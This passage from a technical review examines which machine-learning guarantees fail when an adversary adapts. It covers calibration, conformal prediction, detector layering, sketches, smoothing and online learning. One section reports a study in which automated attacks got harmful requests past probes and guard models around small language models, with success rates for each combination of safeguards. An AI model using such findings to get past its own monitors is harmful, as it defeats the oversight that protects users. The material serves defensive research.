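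Only the rewriting attack produces a program that a criminal could use. AdvDA did fairly well against this attack with no special training, but that may be due to the way this detector processes images, since the same attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against a different detector.

### What attackers do in practice

Resistance to tiny, carefully calculated changes may matter less than the research suggests if attackers rarely make them. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real case in which an attacker would have to alter a given input so slightly that nobody could tell, but found no compelling one. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture heavily, because the viewers don't mind. A spammer can design an image from scratch. A vandal who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop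 sign can knock the sign over.

Many attacks developed in research depend on gradients, which show how each small change to an input would affect the model's answer. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) found no such attack in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. They then obtained data from a security company whose deployed deep-learning system detects phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages and passed them to human experts. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small number of the others and found tricks that had been known for decades.

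This suggests that the detector had more trouble with unfamiliar pages than with calculated evasion. But the experts never saw pages that the detector confidently accepted, so the most successful attacks would be missing, as they are from malware archives. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet prove the claim in their title. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on detecting network intrusions, still reports no concrete evidence that real attackers use gradients, but it bases this on earlier work by Apruzzese.

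Attackers can do well without gradients. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winning team took longer to submit its solution, so the number of queries doesn't fully measure the effort an attack takes. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes and keeps whichever works best. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) calls unsophisticated attacks more probable and "just as hard to defend against".

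### When one defence is enough

The same defence can work against both attackers and natural shift if the attackers don't react to the model. Gilmer and colleagues point out that any attack method that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, so the defender can collect examples and train on them. Retraining can therefore work against phishers who reuse old tricks on every target, until they start to study the detector.

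A defence can also work for both if it doesn't depend on the model being right. Vandals and wind can both take down a stop sign, and some junctions that should have a sign don't. A car that can cross such a junction safely is protected from both threats, and its designers don't need to know why the sign is missing.

In other cases, training on attacks helps against a natural change only if the change resembles those attacks, as random noise and neighbouring video frames do to some extent. Engineers can add more kinds of change to the training, but this may make the model less accurate. Training AdvDA on the stronger pixel attacks reduced the share of ordinary malware it caught from 70% to under 58%.

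Testing for each threat separately can also miss a weakness that appears only when the two coincide. HAT ranked 22nd under attack on the original pictures, and with no attack it was 69% accurate on shifted pictures, about the same as models with similar scores. It collapsed only when the testers attacked it on noisy pictures.

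## Which guarantees hold only when the environment is passive?

A theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody has thought of, while experiments cover only the changes and attacks that researchers try. But many standard guarantees in machine learning assume that nobody studies the model before choosing what to send it.

They fail in much the same way. Let B be the set of inputs that model f gets wrong. An average-case guarantee limits P(B), the share of ordinary cases that fall in B, but B can still contain plenty of inputs. If the distribution changes from P to Q, and no input becomes more than M times as common as before, then:

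Q(B) ≤ M × P(B)

Suppose f gets 1% of ordinary cases wrong, and call that set of cases B. If a change of season makes no kind of case more than M = 5 times as common, the error rate can't exceed 5%. An opponent who has found B sends only inputs from B, which makes them 100 times as common and raises the error rate to 100%. Engineers can sometimes estimate M for a passive shift from past years, but past years are a poor guide to what an opponent will do next.

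### Held-out error

The usual guarantee for a test score comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For n test cases:

probability that the score is off by more than t ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

With 10,000 test cases, the measured error is within 1.4 percentage points of the true error in at least 95% of tests. Like the rule of three, this guarantee holds only if engineers chose f without using the test cases and future cases come from P. An opponent breaks the second condition, though the measured error is still a good estimate of f's error on cases from everyone else.

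### Reweighting old data

Importance weighting corrects a test score for covariate shift. Each old case gets a weight, called the density ratio, equal to how much more common that input has become:

w(x) = P′(x) / P(x)

estimated new error = average of w(x) × error on x

Suppose a spam filter misjudges 2% of 900 English test emails and 10% of 100 Spanish ones, for an overall error of 2.8%. The service then expands, and half its email will be in Spanish. Weighting each English test email by 0.56 and each Spanish one by 5 to match that mix gives an estimated error of 6%.

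The correction makes the estimate less precise, because it relies heavily on a few cases. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

Here the 1,000 emails have an effective sample size of about 360. If only one had been in Spanish, its weight would have been 500 and the effective sample size about 4. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) points out that the finite-sample guarantees need the average squared weight to be finite, which is often untrue in practice. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the existing work assumes that the weights either have an upper limit or are known exactly.

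An opponent can also break the assumption of overlapping support, which means that every input that can occur now could also have occurred before. If spammers start to put their text in pictures, and no test email contained a picture, then P(x) for the new emails is zero under the old distribution, and we can't estimate how the filter handles them by reweighting the old emails. The assumption that P(y | x) stays the same fails when spammers copy the wording of business email.

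The method also assumes the new distribution doesn't depend on the model. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) notes that in standard covariate shift the test distribution is fixed beforehand and can't change with the training data. Weights estimated from spam that arrives while f is running describe Q(f), so they can't correct the score of a new filter, g.

### The domain adaptation bound, term by term

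Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, allow the labelling rule to change too. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on email from current users (the source) and then given to a new user (the target), whose email has no labels yet. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier h in a class H satisfies:

target error ≤ source error + ½d + 4√[(2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m] + λ

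The source error is how often h is wrong on the old users' email.

The divergence, d, measures how different the two streams of email look to classifiers in H. Any two of these classifiers disagree on some fraction of the old emails and some fraction of the new ones, and ½d is the largest gap between those fractions for any pair. If the pair with the largest gap disagrees on 2% of the old emails and 7% of the new ones, ½d is 5 percentage points. Engineers can estimate d without labels by training classifiers to tell the two streams apart.

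The square-root term accounts for the error in estimating d from m unlabelled emails in each stream. It grows with v, the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class is.

Finally, λ is the lowest combined error, source plus target, that any single classifier in H can achieve. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well on both streams, and we can't expect training on the old email to produce a good filter for the new user.

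The proof compares h with h*, the classifier that achieves λ. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on the target at most ½d more often than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. So the target error of h is at most its source error plus ½d plus λ, where λ is the sum of h*'s errors on the source and the target.

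The bound is loose even without an opponent. A source error of 3%, a ½d of 5 points and a λ of 2% add up to 10%, but the square-root term adds about 22 points more for a class with a VC dimension of 100 and a million unlabelled emails from each stream.

Ben-David and colleagues assume that both samples are drawn independently from their streams. Their bound holds for every h in the class, but only for a fixed target distribution that doesn't depend on which h the engineers choose. If spammers react to the chosen h, the target changes. The inequality would still hold for the email that arrives after they react, but nobody can calculate its right-hand side in advance, because no sample of that email exists yet. If the spammers copy legitimate email closely enough, λ also rises, and the engineers can't detect that from unlabelled data.

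### Calibrated probabilities

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies:

P(spam | the model gives a probability of s) = s

Suppose a filter gives 10,000 emails a 5% probability of being spam, and 500 of them are spam, so the filter is calibrated at that score. Spammers then disguise 4,500 more messages until they get the same score. Now 5,000 of the 14,500 emails with that score are spam, or 34%. Passive shift can also ruin calibration, as in the influenza example, where the disease became more common. A fresh labelled sample is enough to correct the probabilities there, and the correction lasts until the rate changes again. Spammers can respond to a correction by aiming for a different score.

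Engineers have a similar problem when they set a threshold. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested one safeguard against both threats. The safeguard was a probe that looks for signs of a harmful request in a language model's internal activity. They set its threshold to block 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions, but the same threshold blocked 26% of harmless requests written as counterparts to harmful ones. The probe also blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful requests, but none of 300 that an automated attacker had adapted to get past it.

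### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, produces a set of possible labels instead of a single answer. The set contains the true label with a probability that the user chooses, such as 90%. In the split version, engineers train a model on some of their data and keep n other labelled cases for calibration. They then take four steps:

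1. For each calibration case, calculate a score for how badly the true label fits. A common choice is s(x, y) = 1 − the model's probability for y.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For a target of 1 − α, let q be the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new input x, output every label y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, q is the 90th lowest score. If q is 0.7, the set includes every label to which the model assigns a probability of at least 30%. For a picture with probabilities of 50% for cat, 40% for dog and 10% for fox, the output is {cat, dog}.

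The proof requires only that the new case and the 99 calibration cases be exchangeable. The new case's score is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it has at least a 90% chance of ranking in the lowest 90, in which case the true label is in the set. This holds for any data distribution and any model, although a bad model will produce large sets.

Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) stress in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* that conformal prediction's coverage guarantee is an average over all inputs. Suppose the prediction sets contain the true label for 900 of 1,000 ordinary pictures. An opponent who can find pictures like the other 100 sends only those, and the sets contain the true label for none of them. If the opponent supplies a fifth of all pictures and the rest are ordinary, overall coverage falls from 90% to 0.8 × 90%,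 or 72%.

An adversary can also reduce coverage by altering ordinary cases. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) writes coverage under attack as F_adv(q), the share of attacked cases whose true label scores at or below the threshold q. Because engineers chose q using clean cases, this share can be far below the 90% target. If the attack drives the model's probability for the true label close to zero, coverage falls to zero.

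Calibrating on attacked cases helps if engineers guess the attack correctly. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, attacked both the calibration and test pictures. When both attacks are equally strong, the two sets are exchangeable again. If the real attack is stronger than the one used for calibration, coverage falls. With a suitable calibration attack strength, though, coverage stayed between 88% and 92% over a range of test attack strengths. The experiments used an attack that alters each picture in a single step, and a more persistent attacker could do more damage.

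An attack can also leave coverage intact but make the prediction sets less useful. In *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* (2024), three conformal methods kept good coverage under a strong attack on ordinary image classifiers, but only by listing nearly every possible label. On clean images, the sets averaged 1.03 labels for a ten-category task and 2.39 for a hundred-category one.

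### The weighted version

Tibshirani and colleagues extended conformal prediction to covariate shift by combining it with importance weighting. Each calibration score counts in proportion to its density ratio, and so does the new case, whose own score is unknown and therefore counts as infinite:

share of the new case = w(x) / [Σ w(xᵢ) + w(x)]

q is then the score below which 90% of the total weight lies. If the new case has more than 10% of the weight, q is infinite and the output includes every possible answer. So with correct weights, the method gives an uninformative answer, not a misleading one, when a case is too unlike the calibration data.

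They tested it on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, predicting a range of sound levels for each. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, the ordinary method's ranges covered 90.2% of the true values when nothing had changed, but only 82.2% after the researchers made some kinds of wing and airflow more common. The weighted method brought coverage back to 90.8%, though its results varied more from split to split because the effective sample size was smaller.

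In that experiment, the researchers had created the shift, so they knew the correct weights. In practice, engineers would have to estimate the weights from a large sample of new inputs. The guarantee also requires the other conditions of importance weighting: overlapping support, an unchanged P(y | x), and a new distribution that doesn't depend on the data used to build the sets.

A conformal guarantee can hold even when the test inputs depend on the training data, if we know how the inputs were chosen. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) studies scientists who train a model on known molecules and use it to choose which molecules to test next. Because the scientists know how they made the choice, they can calculate the weights needed to keep the guarantee. A defender usually doesn't know how an attacker chooses inputs, so can't calculate these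 weights. Online conformal methods don't require this knowledge, because they adjust the prediction sets as errors are observed.

### Three detectors and one in a million

Engineers often add more detectors in case one fails. If three detectors each miss 1% of attacks and fail independently, all three miss 0.01³ of attacks, or one in a million.

Independence is a strong assumption even without an opponent. For two detectors with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the exact formula is:

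both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here ρ is the correlation between the two detectors' misses on the same inputs. If each detector misses 1% of attacks, both miss one attack in 10,000 when ρ = 0 and about one in 200 when ρ = 0.5.

An opponent needs an input that gets past all three detectors, but he can build it in stages if he can tell which detector blocked him and a change that fools one doesn't undo his progress against the others. If each detector misses one attempt in a hundred, he needs about 100 attempts for each, or 300 in all, instead of the million he would need by drawing inputs at random.

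Alotaibi and Ahmed tested how far real safeguards depart from independence. They put seven around Vicuna-7B, a small open language model with weak safeguards of its own, and ran automated attacks adapted to each of the seven, using 100 harmful requests and three independent runs. One safeguard, a separate "guard" model that screens requests and answers, provided nearly all the protection, so they also tested the other six without it.

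| Safeguards in use | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Best of the six, alone | 65% |
| All six, predicted from separate tests | 47% |
| All six, attacked together | 57% |
| Guard model alone | 3% |
| All seven, attacked together | 2% |

The prediction of 47% is the share of requests that got past all six safeguards when the attacker targeted each one separately. It was too optimistic, even though it allowed for some overlap between the safeguards' failures. Multiplying the six individual success rates, as if the safeguards failed independently, gives about 14%. That figure is too low partly because it counts the model's own refusals six times. On Llama-2, which refuses far more readily, the prediction from the separate tests was 1.3%, but the combined attack succeeded on 6.3% of requests.

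Correlations between pairs of the six designs ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Much of the correlation arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others. Two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62, and allowing for differences between requests removed 71% of the average correlation. The study therefore found clear dependence, but no evidence that it came from particular pairs of designs, such as similar ones sharing blind spots.

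The guard model let through 3% of attempts in the main experiment, but 19% against a different attacker, another language model that rewrote the requests and made about a thirtieth as many tries. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that the engineering theory of redundant components assumes a fixed distribution of demands, whereas here an opponent chooses them. The seven layers together also refused 83% of 100 harmless requests, compared with 8% for the model alone.

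The two models are small and old, and the attacks used single messages, so these percentages probably don't apply to current commercial systems. The method still applies, because testers have to attack the whole set of safeguards to know what it will stop.

### Algorithms that rely on hidden randomness

Some algorithms make random choices that are very unlikely to go wrong for any given input. This guarantee usually assumes that whoever chose the input knew nothing about the random choices.

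Linear sketches are an example. Suppose an email service wants to measure how much its traffic changed between two days. Let xᵢ be the change in the number of messages from sender i. The overall change is the Euclidean norm, √(Σxᵢ²), but storing a number for each of a billion senders takes too much memory. A linear sketch instead stores k weighted sums of the changes, with randomly chosen weights. In matrix notation, it stores Ax, where A has k rows. Engineers also use sketches to count distinct items and find the most frequent ones.

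For any x chosen in advance, a suitable random A gives an accurate estimate with high probability. But no A with fewer rows than there are senders works for every x. For example, a sketch of three senders' changes a, b and c might store only a + b and b − c. If a is 1 and b and c are both −1, both stored values are zero, although the norm of x is about 1.7. Somebody who doesn't know A is very unlikely to choose such an input by chance.

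Hardt and Woodruff (2012), in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?*, proved that an attacker can find inputs that a linear sketch gets wrong by using only its answers. The attacker submits random inputs and keeps those that the sketch reports as large. On average, these point slightly more towards the directions that the sketch measures. By combining many of them, he learns one such direction almost exactly, and then he looks for the next. Once he knows nearly all of the directions, he sends inputs that avoid them, and the sketch makes frequent mistakes. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the sketch. The attack works on every linear sketch unless its matrix has almost as many rows as the input has entries, even if the algorithm that interprets the sketch has unlimited computing power.

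Engineers can slow the attacker by using new random weights for each answer, or by adding noise so that each answer reveals less about A. *Breaking the Quadratic Barrier* (2025) describes a version of the second approach that keeps about √t independent sketches to answer t queries and combines their results. *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* (Cohen and Stemmer, 2026) settled how much such defences can achieve. The table ignores constants and logarithmic factors and assumes a fixed level of accuracy.

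| How the inputs are chosen, and the defence | Accurate answers from k stored numbers |
|---|---|
| In advance, no defence | exponentially many in k |
| After seeing earlier answers, new weights each time | about k |
| After seeing earlier answers, noise added | about k² |

They proved that no linear sketch can withstand much more than k² queries. Their attack succeeds even if the defender knows the attack algorithm and changes how she interprets the sketch after every query. With 1,000 stored numbers, the limit is roughly a million queries. After that, the service needs new random weights, and Hardt and Woodruff point out that it may no longer have the original data needed to build a new sketch.

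The proof covers only linear maps, so it doesn't set a limit for neural networks. But it casts doubt on a related defence for classifiers, which summarises each input in a fixed way and retrains only the rule that interprets the summary.

### Test sets that people use again

Reusing a test set causes the same problem, even when the engineers are honest. Once they use one score to decide what to try next, their choice of f depends partly on the test cases.

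In an invented example, a competition has 10,000 test cases with yes-or-no answers that nobody can predict, so any model's true accuracy is 50%. A contestant submits 1,000 sets of random guesses. About half score slightly above 50%, and he reverses every guess in the rest. He then combines all 1,000 sets by majority vote. The combined guesses score about 60% on the test set, and would score about 79% with 10,000 submissions, but they would still be right only half the time on new cases.

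In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) calculated how many test cases are needed to evaluate m models to within an error of τ. If engineers choose all the models in advance, they need only about (log m)/τ² cases, so testing many more models takes few extra cases. If each choice can depend on earlier scores, and the test reports plain averages, the number of cases must grow in proportion to m. Adding random noise to each score reduces this to roughly √m.

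The noise works by providing differential privacy, a property researchers first developed to protect personal data. An algorithm has this property if changing any single record hardly affects the probability of any output. Dwork and colleagues proved that a model chosen using only the outputs of such an algorithm will, with high probability, score about as well on new data as on the test set. The contestant's trick depends on tiny differences between scores, which the noise hides.

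In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) turned this into a practical method called Thresholdout. It compares a model's average results on the training and test sets. If the two are close, the engineer learns only that they agree. If they differ, the engineer gets an estimate with noise added. With n test cases, the method can answer a number of queries exponential in n, as long as the engineer's models overfit no more than about n² times.

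The harm from reusing a test set varies in practice. Dwork and colleagues cite Kaggle competitions, where final scores on an unused test set often revealed significant overfitting to the reused one. However, the ranking of models hardly changed on Recht and colleagues' new test sets for long-used image benchmarks, and severe overfitting to those benchmarks would probably have changed it.

These repairs keep a score honest as an estimate of ordinary error, but they don't help against an opponent who attacks the finished model.

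### What remains of each guarantee

| Guarantee | Assumption that adaptation breaks | What remains under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out error bound | Future cases come from the test distribution | An estimate of error for ordinary users |
| Importance weighting | New inputs overlap with old ones and don't depend on the model | A correction for known passive shifts |
| Domain adaptation bound | Engineers can sample the target before choosing a model | A true inequality that nobody can calculate in advance |
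| Calibrated probabilities | Cases with the same score keep the same mix of labels | Little, until engineers recalibrate on new labels |
| Split conformal prediction | New and calibration cases are exchangeable | 90% coverage of ordinary cases and possibly none of attacked ones |
| Weighted conformal prediction | Engineers know the density ratio, and it is finite | Coverage after known passive shifts |
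| Layers of detectors | Failures are independent | The failure rate of the whole system against the attackers who tested it |
| Linear sketch | Nobody chooses inputs after seeing answers | About k² accurate answers, with added noise |
| Reused test set | Nobody chooses models after seeing scores | A valid estimate of ordinary error, with added noise and limited use |

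## Which guarantees survive an opponent, and what do they cost?

A guarantee can hold against an opponent if it covers every input, or every sequence of inputs, the opponent could choose. Several such guarantees exist, but they require engineers to give up something, such as accuracy or an answer in every case.

### A vote among noisy copies

Randomized smoothing protects an image classifier from an attacker's small changes by adding much larger random ones. To label a picture, engineers make many copies, add random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, run an ordinary classifier f on each copy and take the most common answer. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out how much an attacker must alter the picture before the most common answer can change.

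Suppose f labels a share p of the noisy copies "cat". The attacker changes the picture by a distance r, and the whole cloud of copies moves with it. Many different classifiers would label a share p of the original copies "cat". Of these, the worst for the defender has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, at a distance of σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from the picture. For that classifier, the share of copies labelled "cat" after the change is:

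Φ[Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ]

"Cat" keeps its majority as long as this share is above one half, so the vote can't change if:

r < σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ at 0.5 and p at 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. This formula is a theorem for the vote, and Ford and colleagues found it roughly right for ordinary neural networks.

The proof assumes nothing about f or about how the attacker found the change. The attacker may know the model, the noise level and the theorem, but not the noise samples, which the defender draws after the attacker has chosen the image. The guarantee does not extend beyond the radius. Cohen and colleagues also proved that p alone cannot certify a larger radius, because for any change longer than the radius, some classifier with the same p would fail.

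Engineers have to estimate p by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the rule of three puts p above 0.997 with 95% confidence, which certifies a radius of 1.37 when σ is 0.5. A million copies with the same label would raise the radius only to about 2.3.

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the vote labels correctly with a large enough certified radius. The table shows the 2019 results on ImageNet, with the best noise level for each radius.

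| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy of the same classifier with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 12% | 44% |

Later methods do much better. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues reached 71% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 by using a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports 67% at a radius of 1 and 42% at 2 for a related method, DensePure, but DensePure took about 12 times as long to run as plain smoothing.

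Low noise works best for small radii and high noise for large ones. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) therefore uses a second model to set the noise level for each picture. It smooths that model too, so an attacker can't change the noise level by slightly altering the picture. On ImageNet, this improved on earlier methods by 9% to 17% at radii from 0.5 to 1.5, with about 60% more computation per picture.

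The guarantee covers very small changes. Within a radius of 1, an attacker can change one pixel value completely, or 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255 each. A standard ImageNet input has about 150,000 values, and raising every one by a single step moves the picture a distance of 1.5. So a picture with a certified radius of 0.64 is safe from an attacker who knows everything about the model and stays within that distance, but the guarantee doesn't cover the same scene in slightly brighter light.

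### The worst case in a chosen set

Distributionally robust optimization offers a similar guarantee for changes to the whole distribution. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) describes it as learning with guarantees under the worst shift within a specified set, here the set U introduced earlier. If engineers can find the model with the lowest worst-case error over U, its error on any distribution in U is at most the worst-case error they calculated, even if an opponent picks the distribution.

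The earlier example, in which model B did better on unusual cases and model A on common ones, shows the trade-off. If U contains every mix in which unusual cases make up between a tenth and a half of the total, the robust choice is B. It scores 2.5 points higher than A in the worst mix, but 3.5 points lower when only a tenth of cases are unusual.

An opponent can easily leave this set. If he sends only unusual cases, B's accuracy falls to 60%, and if he finds one case that B gets wrong and repeats it, accuracy falls to zero.

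Engineers could choose a wider set, such as every distribution that differs from P in at most 5% of its probability. If a filter's error rate on P is 2%, its error rate then can't exceed 7%, whatever attackers do with that 5%. But if attackers send half of all email, the set has to allow for a 50% change, and the limit rises to 52%.

### Following the best of several filters

Online learning does not assume a fixed distribution. In each round, the learner follows one of N "experts", such as spam filters, and then sees every expert's loss, a number between 0 and 1. A standard method starts each expert with a weight of 1 and picks one at random in each round, with probability proportional to its weight. After the round, it multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss).

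Regret is the learner's total expected loss minus the total loss of the best single filter. With η set to √(8 ln N / T), after T rounds:

regret ≤ √(½ T ln N)

With 10 filters and 10,000 rounds, the learner makes at most about 107 more mistakes than the best filter, or roughly one extra mistake per hundred rounds. With 1,000 filters, the limit rises only to 186.

The proof uses the total weight of the filters, which is always at least the best filter's weight and so stays high if one filter does well. But the learner picks a filter at random in proportion to the weights, so the total falls quickly whenever the learner's expected loss is high. The learner therefore can't do badly for long while one filter does well. This holds even if an opponent sees all the weights before choosing each message, as long as he doesn't know which filter the next random draw will pick.

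The method needs a correct label in every round to calculate each filter's loss. Low regret also only means that the learner does almost as well as the best available filter, so if that filter misses 40% of spam, the learner may miss 41%.

### Losses that the learner provoked

An oblivious opponent fixes every message in advance, so the loss in each round depends only on the filter in use at the time. An adaptive opponent also reacts to earlier choices. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, show that ordinary regret then loses much of its meaning. They write the loss in round t as fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ), which can depend on every choice so far. If the learner chose X₁, X₂ and so on, and y is the best single filter:

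regret = Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y)

policy regret = Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − Σ fₜ(y, …, y)

Ordinary regret compares the learner's loss with the loss it would have had if it had used y while the opponent still reacted to its real choices, which is impossible. Policy regret applies the counterfactual test to losses by comparing the learner's loss with the loss it would have had if it had used y from the start and the opponent had reacted to y.

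This example is based on a proof by Arora and colleagues. In the first of 10,000 rounds, a service tosses a coin to choose between two spam filters. If it picks B, spammers give up. If it picks A, they buy a tool that defeats both filters from then on, and the service loses the remaining 9,999 rounds. In that case its ordinary regret is zero, because the tool would have defeated B too. Its policy regret is 9,999, because it would have lost nothing by using B from the start.

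Arora and colleagues prove that, for any learner, some adaptive opponent makes policy regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

A learner can limit policy regret against an opponent that remembers only the last m rounds by keeping each choice for a batch of more than m rounds. After the first m rounds of a batch, the opponent is reacting only to the current choice, so the remaining losses show how that choice would perform in the long run.

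Batching slows learning. With two filters, a million rounds and a learner that sees only the loss of the filter in use, one well-known method has an ordinary regret of at most about 3,100. If the opponent remembers one round, batches of 75 rounds limit policy regret to about 40,000. A short memory is also a strong assumption, because a spammer who has built a tool is unlikely to forget it.

### Opponents who can't aim precisely

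The regret limit for N experts gives no guarantee when there are infinitely many. Suppose the right rule is to block every message with a risk score above some threshold between 0 and 1. An opponent can always send a message whose score is in the middle of the range where the threshold might still lie, and give it whichever label the learner is less likely to predict. The learner is then wrong at least half the time on average, however long this continues, even though some threshold fits every label so far. *Online Learning* (2011) uses thresholds to show how much harder it can be to learn against an opponent than from random examples, where thresholds are among the easiest rules to learn.

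*Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2020) studies a middle case, a smoothed opponent, who chooses each input before random noise shifts it slightly. In the threshold example, every message halves the range the opponent has to hit, so if noise shifts each score by about a thousandth, the strategy stops working after roughly ten rounds. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021) shows that regret against a smoothed opponent who adapts is nearly the same as in ordinary learning from a fixed set of data.

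The assumption might suit an attacker who holds a printed picture in front of a camera, but not one who controls every byte of a file. The result also concerns ordinary regret, which can still fail to reflect losses that the learner provoked.

### Prediction sets that correct themselves

Conformal prediction loses its guarantee when new cases are not exchangeable with the calibration cases. One remedy is a safety margin. Sets calibrated to contain the true answer 95% of the time will still do so at least 90% of the time if no more than 5% of the probability moves. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, instead adjust the sets after every case:

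αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target miss rate, αₜ is the rate used to build the next set, and errₜ is 1 if the last set missed the true answer and 0 if not. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. A success raises αₜ by 0.0005. After T cases, the share of misses differs from α by at most:

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (Tγ)

If α₁ is also 0.1, the margin is 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 cases, so between 8.2% and 11.8% of the sets miss. After 1,000 cases the margin is 18 percentage points, so the guarantee is very weak.

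The guarantee holds for every sequence of data, including one that an opponent makes up while watching the prediction sets. If αₜ falls below 0, the next set includes every possible answer and can't miss, so αₜ goes back up. If αₜ rises above 1, the next set is empty and must miss, so αₜ comes back down. This means αₜ always stays in or near the range from 0 to 1. Since each miss or success moves αₜ by a known amount, the share of misses can't stay far from 10%.

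Gibbs and Candès tested the method on how much share prices move from day to day. During the 2008 financial crisis, which was a passive shift, the usual prediction sets for the mortgage company Fannie Mae often missed the true value, while the adaptive sets still contained it close to 90% of the time.

An opponent can't change the long-run number of misses much, but he can influence which cases the method misses. The guarantee allows up to 1,181 misses among 10,000 payments, so if 200 of the payments are fraudulent, the method could miss all of them and still satisfy the guarantee. The opponent can also choose when the misses happen. If he first sends 800 easy cases, αₜ rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and the prediction sets shrink. He can then cause about 110 misses in a row before the sets grow to include every possible label.

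Every update also needs the true answer, which a bank may not have for weeks. If the bank records an unnoticed fraud as genuine, the method counts a miss as a success and makes its sets smaller.

### Declining to answer

A classifier can avoid some mistakes by refusing to label suspicious cases. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, turn this into a guarantee that covers arbitrary attacks, however large the changes. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works in this order:

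1. The defender trains a classifier h on n labelled cases.
2. The attacker, who knows h and the algorithm, takes a batch of n ordinary new cases and changes as many as he likes, in any way.
3. Rejectron looks for another classifier of the same type that agrees with h on the training cases but disagrees with it on many of the new ones. It rejects every case on which the two disagree.
4. It repeats the search until no such classifier is left.

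If h were still wrong about many of the accepted cases, the correct rule would agree with h on the training data and disagree on those cases. Rejectron would have found that rule, or one like it, and continued rejecting cases. The attacker's knowledge doesn't help him because the defender sees the attacker's whole batch before deciding what to reject. In a Stackelberg game, by contrast, the defender commits first.

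With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm mislabels at most a share ε of the batch, and rejects at most a share ε of the ordinary cases as they were before the attacker changed any, where:

ε = √[(2d/n) log₂(2n)] + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

Here d is the VC dimension. If d is 100 and n is a million, ε is about 6.5%. The total share of cases rejected is not limited to ε. If the attacker changes 30% of the batch, Rejectron may reject up to 36.5% of it, but the attacker can't make it reject many unchanged cases.

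An experiment with handwritten letters shows why the defender needs to see a whole batch. Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on eight lower-case letters. For an attack, they took one misclassified example of each letter and made 3,000 almost identical copies. SelectiveNet, an existing classifier that accepts or rejects each case separately, had an error rate of 77%. When they replaced the copies with capital letters, SelectiveNet rejected most of them and its error rate was 0.8%. A simplified variant of Rejectron, which compared the whole batch with the training data, kept both errors and rejections low in both tests.

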